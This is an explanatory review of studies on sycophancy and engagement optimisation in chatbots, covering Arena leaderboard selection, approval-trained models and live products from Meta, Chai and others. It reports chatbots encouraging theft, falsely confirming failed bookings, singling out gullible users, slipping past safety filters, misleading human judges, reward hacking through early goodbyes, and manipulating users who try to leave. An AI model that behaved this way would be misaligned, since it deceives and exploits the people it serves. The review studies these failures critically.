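*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million Arena contests and identified 27 private models that Meta had tested on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Companies could test such models under false names and didn't have to publish the scores of those they chose not to release.

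Submitting several models and picking the highest scorer is best-of-N applied to whole models instead of single answers. Some of the benefit is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

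Fresh votes after release would gradually remove this kind of luck, but not the advantage of choosing a version that voters really like more. In a second trial, two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, although the developers had considered both strong candidates for release. Some of that difference may again be luck, but repeated testing lets a company find the version with the most popular manner without training any model to please.

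Companies can also train on what they learn from the Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model, with Arena material making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on questions taken from the Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena material to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The corresponding scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain did not reflect greater knowledge. It need not reflect sycophancy either, since practice on similar questions could explain much of the improvement. The Arena's questions are often repetitive, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

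The paper also criticises unequal access to data. It estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data through their models' contests, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. It also reports that the operators had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Such removals can distort the ranking if the questions change over time, because the removed models keep scores they earned on older questions.

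Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper's simulations of how much repeated testing helps. They said that every developer was free to submit models for testing, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. They also rejected the demand to publish scores for unreleased models, because the public could not try those models. They did agree to change how they select models for contests.

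That reply addresses the charge of favouritism better than it does the concern about pleasing voters. If every company tested 27 versions and released the most popular one, the competition would be fair, but models would be selected even more strongly for popularity.

### From people's choices to a model's behaviour

Audits of preference data can show which answers win, but not what a model will learn from them. For example, when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, two kinds of sycophancy became less common: adopting a user's wrong suggestion and repeating a user's mistake about who had written a poem.

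The result was worse when the answers came from a model instructed to deceive. For the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the reward model chose from 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have reduced this to 25%, so in roughly half the cases the reward model chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. Selecting answers by reward model score can therefore reduce sycophancy in ordinary answers but still fail to filter out persuasive falsehoods.

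A model may also be sycophantic before anyone trains it on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three openly documented models at each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

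Different kinds of sycophancy seem to originate at different stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only been pretrained already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more readily than its pretrained original.

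This last result appears to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that pretrained models often abandoned correct answers under pressure. But the users in that study went on to offer arguments and citations, which may sway a model that would ignore an objection alone.

Neither study rules out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. The example answers used in fine-tuning often come from earlier chatbots, which may have learned sycophancy from people's ratings and can pass it on to a model that imitates them. The preference data for the three models that Yang and colleagues followed also came largely from language models. For example, GPT-4o judged which answers were better for Tülu 3. The small effect of training on that data therefore doesn't show how much sycophancy a model would learn from human votes.

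## Training experiments with approval as the reward

Several research groups have trained models with approval as the reward and compared their behaviour before and after to find out what they learn. The models won more approval, often by encouraging bad decisions or making things up. However, most of the approval came from other language models playing the part of people.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

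*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains a language model on feedback from users instead of paid raters. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

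The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings.

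| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as to drink, gamble or steal | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Bookings | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on risky actions | The user taking the risk, which then went well | Leave out the drawbacks |
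| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicines from work and selling them to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, explained how to keep the stock looking right, and told the pharmacist, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

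Before training, the model almost always behaved properly, except in some conversations about risky actions. Training could reinforce only replies the chatbot produced, so harmful ones had to appear by chance first. They still became the norm within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues saw similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

Training on approval can teach a chatbot to lie about things other than its agreement with the user. In the booking case, the user has no opinion for the chatbot to agree with, but can't see that the booking failed, so they rate a false confirmation higher than the truth.

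### Singling out susceptible users

Most people would probably disapprove of a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Susceptible users, whom a background note described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement, while users described as independent did not. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

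The mathematics of training on approval helps to explain this. Idealised training reweights the answers to each prompt separately, so if the prompt reveals who is susceptible, it hardly matters how rare such users are. If the prompt reveals nothing, the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, and harmful encouragement pays only when

$$p \times \text{gain from a susceptible user} > (1-p) \times \text{loss from any other user}$$

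where $p$ is the share of susceptible users. At 2%, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss.

In a further experiment, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to tell them apart by colour, even though it had nothing to do with gullibility. It learned faster than with the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

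A chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, so a chatbot could exploit their individual weaknesses. They also probably share the misconceptions in their own prompts. Both are reasons to think that thumbs-up ratings from users are riskier training data than ratings from hired raters.

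### Tests and safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users had done so, the scores matched the starting model's. The likely reason is that the tests don't contain the situations that bring out the harmful behaviour.

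They then tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. They did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was under control.

The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations in which the chatbot seemed to behave harmfully. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case, and combining versions did not reliably combine their benefits.

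The filter's failures differed by setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This tactic is harder to recognise as dishonest. In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that got through.

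Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, even when this meant misreading what the user had said. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. But it does suggest that developers shouldn't count on such reasoning to expose the problem.

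### What simulated users can establish

The prompts specified each simulated user's character, and hence roughly what that user would reward. The experiments therefore can't show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to bad advice. Some situations were also contrived. The booking tool failed consistently, and users who took a risk were always glad they had. Williams and colleagues accept both points, and say a study with real users would have been costly and ethically difficult.

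They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback. This is persuasive for therapy talk, where they tested that situation directly. The argument can assume even less about users for the booking result, because anyone might approve of a confirmation before finding out that it was false. It is less persuasive for the risky actions, because it relies on people who do something unwise, enjoy it, and rate the chatbot more highly before any harm appears.

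The simulated conversations were also very short, with one or two replies from the chatbot. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about chatbots that build up a relationship with a user over weeks. Studying those relationships would require tests on real users.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

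A model can also learn from an audience that chooses between rival messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, and were instructed to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and picked one.

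In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the winning messages. In the second, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on them. The table gives the results of the second method. GPT-4o compared each message with its source to find false claims.

| Message | Model | Contests won against untrained version | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
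| Sales pitch | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitch | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statement | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statement | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media post | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media post | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. After training, models were also somewhat more likely to use populist rhetoric in campaign statements and to encourage unsafe behaviour in posts.

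The paper's headline figures sound more dramatic than this. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, while Llama's posts became more accurate. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 6.3% gain came from a training method that raised false claims by only 5.7%. The 14% rise came from another method, which had a smaller gain in sales. The "gain in sales" is a win rate of 56.3% instead of 50%, and involved no real purchases.

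El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants compared 925 pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. This suggests that simulated audiences can predict real people's preferences fairly well, at least for sales pitches.

It is less clear that the false claims won people over. Across 1,024 test products, Qwen made false claims in about four more sales pitches after training, while gaining almost nothing in popularity. Some of the false claims may be a side effect of training a model to write livelier text. Researchers could test this by training another copy of the model on randomly chosen messages, which would show how much the audience's choices contribute.

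### Convincing people without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which real people judged the models' outputs. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one of which had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing two very simple tests, because the people judging its code mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

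The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly. Training the model raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share of outputs that were correct. With the reward model based on Arena votes, the judges accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. For wrong programs, the acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

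The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Programs became harder to read after training, so the judges had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One program from the trained model passed every test its judge had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so their mistakes weren't due to a lack of effort.

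Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that bugs may account for much of this. In the question task, the reward model never saw the passage and the chatbot saw only the beginning of it. They estimate that in almost 90% of cases, the part it saw was not enough to answer the question. The chatbot could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by making its answers sound correct. The three don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated thumbs-up.

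Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer chatbot that could read it, and had the chatbot reason before answering. With these changes, training raised the chatbot's accuracy from 49% to 72%. But they reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, since about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, but nobody has shown that this explains the result there.

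The original researchers reply that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters often don't have time to read a long document. That is a fair reason to withhold it from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why they also withheld it from the chatbot. The two studies suggest that approval training favours persuasion when the model can't find the right answer and the rater can't check the answer it gives. When the model can find the right answer, the same kind of training may make it more accurate.

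### Does sycophancy begin before approval training?

All these experiments started with models that had already learned to answer questions, so they don't show at which stage of training sycophancy first appears. A model might pick it up in pretraining, from the many internet conversations between people who agree, or in supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning), from the example answers.

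Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic produced early evidence that pretraining alone can lead to sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They gave models a short biography of a user who held some opinion, then asked which of two positions was better. Larger models sided with the user much more often than smaller ones. RLHF made little difference, and even models that had only been pretrained sided with the user.

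In 2023, a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist ran one of these tests on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The pretrained models barely favoured the user's view. The original davinci model, for example, sided with the user about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. But some of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were clearly sycophantic. Counting agreement differently or matching Anthropic's prompt more closely did not change the results much. The two companies' pretrained models may have differed, perhaps because of their training text.

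Newer open models look more like Anthropic's. Yang and colleagues ran three tests at each stage of training, including the opinion questions from Perez's study.

| What the test counted | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under pressure | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
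| Protecting the user's self-image in advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |

The tendency to agree with opinions was present after pretraining and grew later, while social sycophancy mostly appeared when the models were trained on example answers. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset evoked it. In all three models, the four datasets that evoked it most strongly came from fine-tuning. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that those datasets caused the behaviour.

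These models could also have learned sycophancy from pretraining text that older chatbots wrote. That can't easily explain Perez's result, because there was far less such text in 2022.

### Confidence and compliance

Counting how often a model changes its answer can be misleading, because a confident model changes its answer less even if the user's opinion influences it just as much. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the two things separately. A model's lead is

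$$\text{lead} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

and the push is the amount by which a suggestion reduces that lead. The suggestion can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a pretrained model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's wrong answer 30%, a lead of 0.7 in natural-log probability. After further training, the probabilities are 95% and 2%, a lead of 3.9. If the user influences both models equally, reducing each lead by 2, only the pretrained model changes its answer.

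In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, training after pretraining made the typical lead between two and twenty times larger. A model that rarely changes its answers may therefore be showing confidence rather than good judgement, and that confidence also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Deference also doesn't fully explain why models move towards a suggested answer, since merely stating that "B" was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

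The models with further training behaved differently in conversation, where they seem to have learned to give way to the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question ("I think the answer is B"), the models adopted it 12–52% of the time. When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered correctly, the models switched 61–100% of the time, and several switched almost as readily on the answers they had been most confident in.

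Preference training did not always make that habit worse. When users objected without giving a reason, it made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer but made OLMo 2 more likely to do so. These results come from multiple-choice questions and mostly from small models, so they may not hold for long answers or for models that reason before answering.

### One model, three apparent origins

The studies disagree about when in training sycophancy arises, even for the same model, OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. Yang and colleagues found that the pretrained version gave up correct answers more often than the finished one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces sycophancy to preference training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, place the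 main increase earlier, in a late phase of pretraining.

Huang and Cai wrote a moral verdict as the model's own answer, then had the user dispute it. In one case, someone had baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. At the end of the main pretraining phase, an opposing opinion raised OLMo 3's chance of abandoning the verdict by 24 percentage points. After another 2,000 training steps, during which the developers began mixing in examples of instructions, it raised the chance by 59 points.

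This may again be because the tests apply different kinds of pressure. Huang and Cai's simulated users disputed a verdict that the model hadn't chosen and may have had little reason to defend. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, used casual hints, wrongly labelled examples and faked earlier replies, and found that pretrained models were generally swayed much less than fully trained ones.

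The researchers who traced sycophancy to the preference stage also tested why neutral preference data can teach it. They replaced the developers' training method with six others that also contrast a preferred answer with a rejected one. All six produced at least as much sycophancy as the original. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples from the data made little difference, so the cause was not simply a batch of flattering answers that could be deleted.

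Across 30 series of models, Huang and Cai found that yielding usually began before fine-tuning, and that later training typically raised or lowered its average rate by about 11 points. Later training had a much clearer effect on which questions a model yielded on, so two models built from the same pretrained network could have similar averages but yield on quite different questions. A developer who compares only average scores before and after training on approval could therefore miss a real change, as happened with the standard tests in the experiments on simulated thumbs-up.

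Approval could still cause sycophancy in commercial chatbots, which may learn from millions of real ratings instead of mostly machine-made preference data. To isolate the effect of approval, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same pairs of answers. One copy would learn from the votes of the people who wrote the prompts, and the other from experts' judgements of accuracy. Any difference in sycophancy between them would then come from the votes.

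## Chatbots optimised for engagement in live products

Companies with millions of users can run trials that academic researchers have to simulate. The few that have published results found that training or selecting a chatbot on users' behaviour can increase how much people use it or approve of it. Most of these companies did not report whether the answers also became less accurate or more sycophantic.

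### Longer conversations and return visits

Chai runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging. It used GPT-J 6B, a small open model, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversation data had led to bland replies.

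The company trained separate reward models on its users' behaviour. One predicted whether the user would send another message after a reply, and another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to regenerate it. The chatbot then drafted four replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N selection, did not change the chatbot itself.

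In A/B tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. Thirty-day retention, the share of new users who were active 30 days after their first conversation, rose by up to 30%. Irvine and colleagues attribute the gain in retention to the longer conversations, but their own month-long trial shows that the two can diverge. The table compares three reward models with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
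|---|---|---|
| User sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies that kept the conversation going lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. A user may send another message because the last reply was confusing, as with the incomplete router instructions, whereas a user who regenerates a reply is probably dissatisfied with it. Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to content, as adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

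Chai asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, ±2.5 percentage points), but one that predicted ratings of at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%. Since 84% of ratings were four stars, a four-star rating was a poor indicator of which replies people found engaging, while one-star ratings identified real failures.

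Irvine and colleagues did not measure accuracy, sycophancy or users' well-being. Accuracy matters when a chatbot plays a mentor, though it may not matter much when one plays a pirate. The paper still has placeholders such as "X%" in place of some results, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

The choice of training signal can also affect a chatbot's tone. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained chatbots on signals in users' responses. Rewarding longer conversations tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages, perhaps because arguments prolong conversations, while rewarding positive sentiment or reactions tended to produce fewer such messages.

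### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get more of these hearts and tested it on the public.

They chose hearts because hearts were linked to retention, which they defined as being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. When the share of replies that a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. A similar increase in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but these are still correlations. Satisfied users may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so getting users to give more hearts would not necessarily improve retention.

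Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so Han and colleagues assembled a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which replies had one. Across ten candidate models that they had not trained for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. Meta could therefore estimate how a new model would affect hearts before any user saw it.

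They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and they differed only in the weight given to hearts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
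| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The A/B test covered at least a million prompts per version. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 and 1,280. The larger increase is hard to attribute to chance. The smaller one is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users, not prompts, to the versions, so one person who hearts everything can count many times.

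Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret, since adding the same number to every score would change the percentages but not the model's behaviour. The difference between two scores is more informative. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and aggressive versions means that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. These are a reward model's estimates, so they don't show what human raters thought of the new versions.

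The most visible change was in tone, with replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Anthropic's classifier found that relationships were among the subjects on which Claude was most sycophantic, so a rise in approval for relationship support is hard to interpret without checking the advice.

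### Saying goodbye too early

People often add a heart as they leave a conversation. In Meta's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. The versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward.

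Rewarding approval and rewarding engagement can favour different replies. A warm farewell may earn a heart reaction from the user, but it also ends the conversation, so Chai's reward for continued conversation would have discouraged it.

Han and colleagues chose hearts as a sign of long-term satisfaction but do not report whether the new versions retained more users. The trial therefore shows that training on hearts produces more hearts, but not that users were more satisfied in the long run.

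Han and colleagues say in an appendix that the heart reward model appeared "poor at discriminating factual vs. non-factual responses", and that they expected it to be useful only for tone and style. Among the replies that had received hearts, they found factual answers that users perceived as correct, so users could presumably also give hearts to convincing mistakes.

The appendix shows that the heart reward could not be relied on to prevent a loss of accuracy. The main safeguard was therefore the helpfulness reward, whose score fell. The appendix does not show that training on hearts made the chatbot less accurate. Han and colleagues recommend separate factuality checks before a release, but they published no results from such checks and no measure of sycophancy.

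### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta also lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters. For each version, it collected conversations, updated its reward models, trained the chatbot and tested the result. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one.

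The first seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024. Meta then compared each of the next eight with the existing version in a week-long A/B test, using two measures. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at least once during the week. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

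| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05%* | −2.9% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues' figures show that six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, four of them by a statistically significant amount. The researchers say that seven versions raised both, but seven is the number that raised each measure separately. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

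Some of these gains came from image generation rather than better conversation. Adding it in version 9 raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone. Depth can also rise without anybody using the product more. If half of all users send two messages a week and the other half send ten, depth is six. If a new version then drives away all the light users, depth rises to ten, because the people who left are no longer counted. It is therefore safer to read depth together with breadth.

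Version 12 shows what can happen when training exploits a reward model's errors. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users' conversations, well above the usual rate, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. Real users engaged less deeply than before. Nie and colleagues concluded that the win rate on user prompts should stay below 65%, and say that later versions stayed within this limit. But version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth, so the wide gap between the two sets of prompts was a better warning sign than a high win rate alone.

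Training can also strengthen a habit that doesn't raise the reward model's score. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, which they attribute to the chatbot imitating earlier messages in the conversation. A change in style after engagement training therefore doesn't prove that users wanted it.

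### Accuracy and flattery in Meta's characters

Nie and colleagues found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. They likened this to the sycophancy problem that OpenAI had described after training on thumbs-up data. They therefore used predicted thumbs-up ratings only to help select example replies for fine-tuning, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

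Even so, they published no measure of sycophancy. They did report that the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, which could mean more warmth, more flattery or both.

The researchers reported accuracy only on standard exams. Version 7 scored 79.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.6% for Meta's own Llama model of the same size. On a test of difficult mathematics, it scored 50.5%, compared with Llama's 68.0%. Later versions did better, and version 14 scored 84.5% on MMLU and 58.7% on the mathematics test, so repeated optimisation for engagement did not steadily reduce the model's knowledge.

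Exams of this kind don't involve a user who hopes to have a mistaken belief confirmed. A model can know the right answer and still not give it. In the experiments with simulated thumbs-up, even tests for sycophancy often failed to detect the harmful behaviour the chatbot had learned.

### A company that measured sycophancy

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, checked for sycophancy while optimising for retention. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe eight rounds of changes to Ash's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. In each round, AI agents analysed recent conversations and proposed new prompts, which clinical experts then reviewed. The company ran an A/B test for about 48 hours and adopted the prompt with the largest gain in next-day retention, provided it passed checks for safety and sycophancy. If no prompt improved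 retention, the company kept the old one.

Multiplying the winners' gains together gives a total increase of 29.4%. That is too high, because the prompt that comes first in a noisy test has usually had some luck. Zhu and colleagues correct for this by moving each result towards the average:

$$\text{adjusted gain} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(y - \mu)$$

Here $y$ is the measured gain, $s$ is its standard error, $\mu$ is the average effect of all 19 candidate prompts (1.02%), and $\tau$ is the estimated spread of their true effects (1.88%). In the last round, the winner had a measured gain of 6.5% with a standard error of 3.1%, so its adjusted gain is 2.5%. The adjusted total for all eight rounds is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Meta's largest gains would shrink much less, because its tests measured each version more precisely relative to the differences between versions.

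In the fourth round, a prompt named "Conversational brevity" had an acceptable effect on retention, but Slingshot rejected it after an automatic check found sycophancy in 13.8% of its messages, compared with 2.7% under the existing prompt. Nobody had asked for flattery, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain why it appeared. The shorter replies may have kept the sympathy and dropped the qualifications. A company that looked only at retention could have adopted this prompt without noticing the increase in sycophancy.

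A prompt change named "Honest over agreeable" won the next round. It raised next-day retention by 5.1%, or 2.6% after the correction. Greater honesty therefore does not have to drive users away, at least in an app that people use for mental health support.

Next-day retention is only a proxy for getting better. Zhu and colleagues accept this and say symptoms change too slowly and cost too much to measure in every test. They cite an earlier study in which people who used Ash more also improved more. Ash may have helped them, but people who feel they are improving also have more reason to keep using it.

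### Apps that resist a goodbye

After eight rounds of optimisation for retention, Ash's prompt included an instruction to respect a user's request to pause and not ask another probing question in the same message. Some companion apps do the opposite. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye.

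The researchers used GPT-4o to play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They counted guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and language suggesting that the user could not leave, as well as milder responses such as "You're leaving already?"

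The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or keep talking. In another experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

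| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 43 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says that it exists solely for the user | 0.93 | 70 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 74 |

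All five manipulative replies briefly delayed people's departure. People stayed an average of 98 seconds after the most effective one, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. The promise of one more thing made them curious, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. About three quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it.

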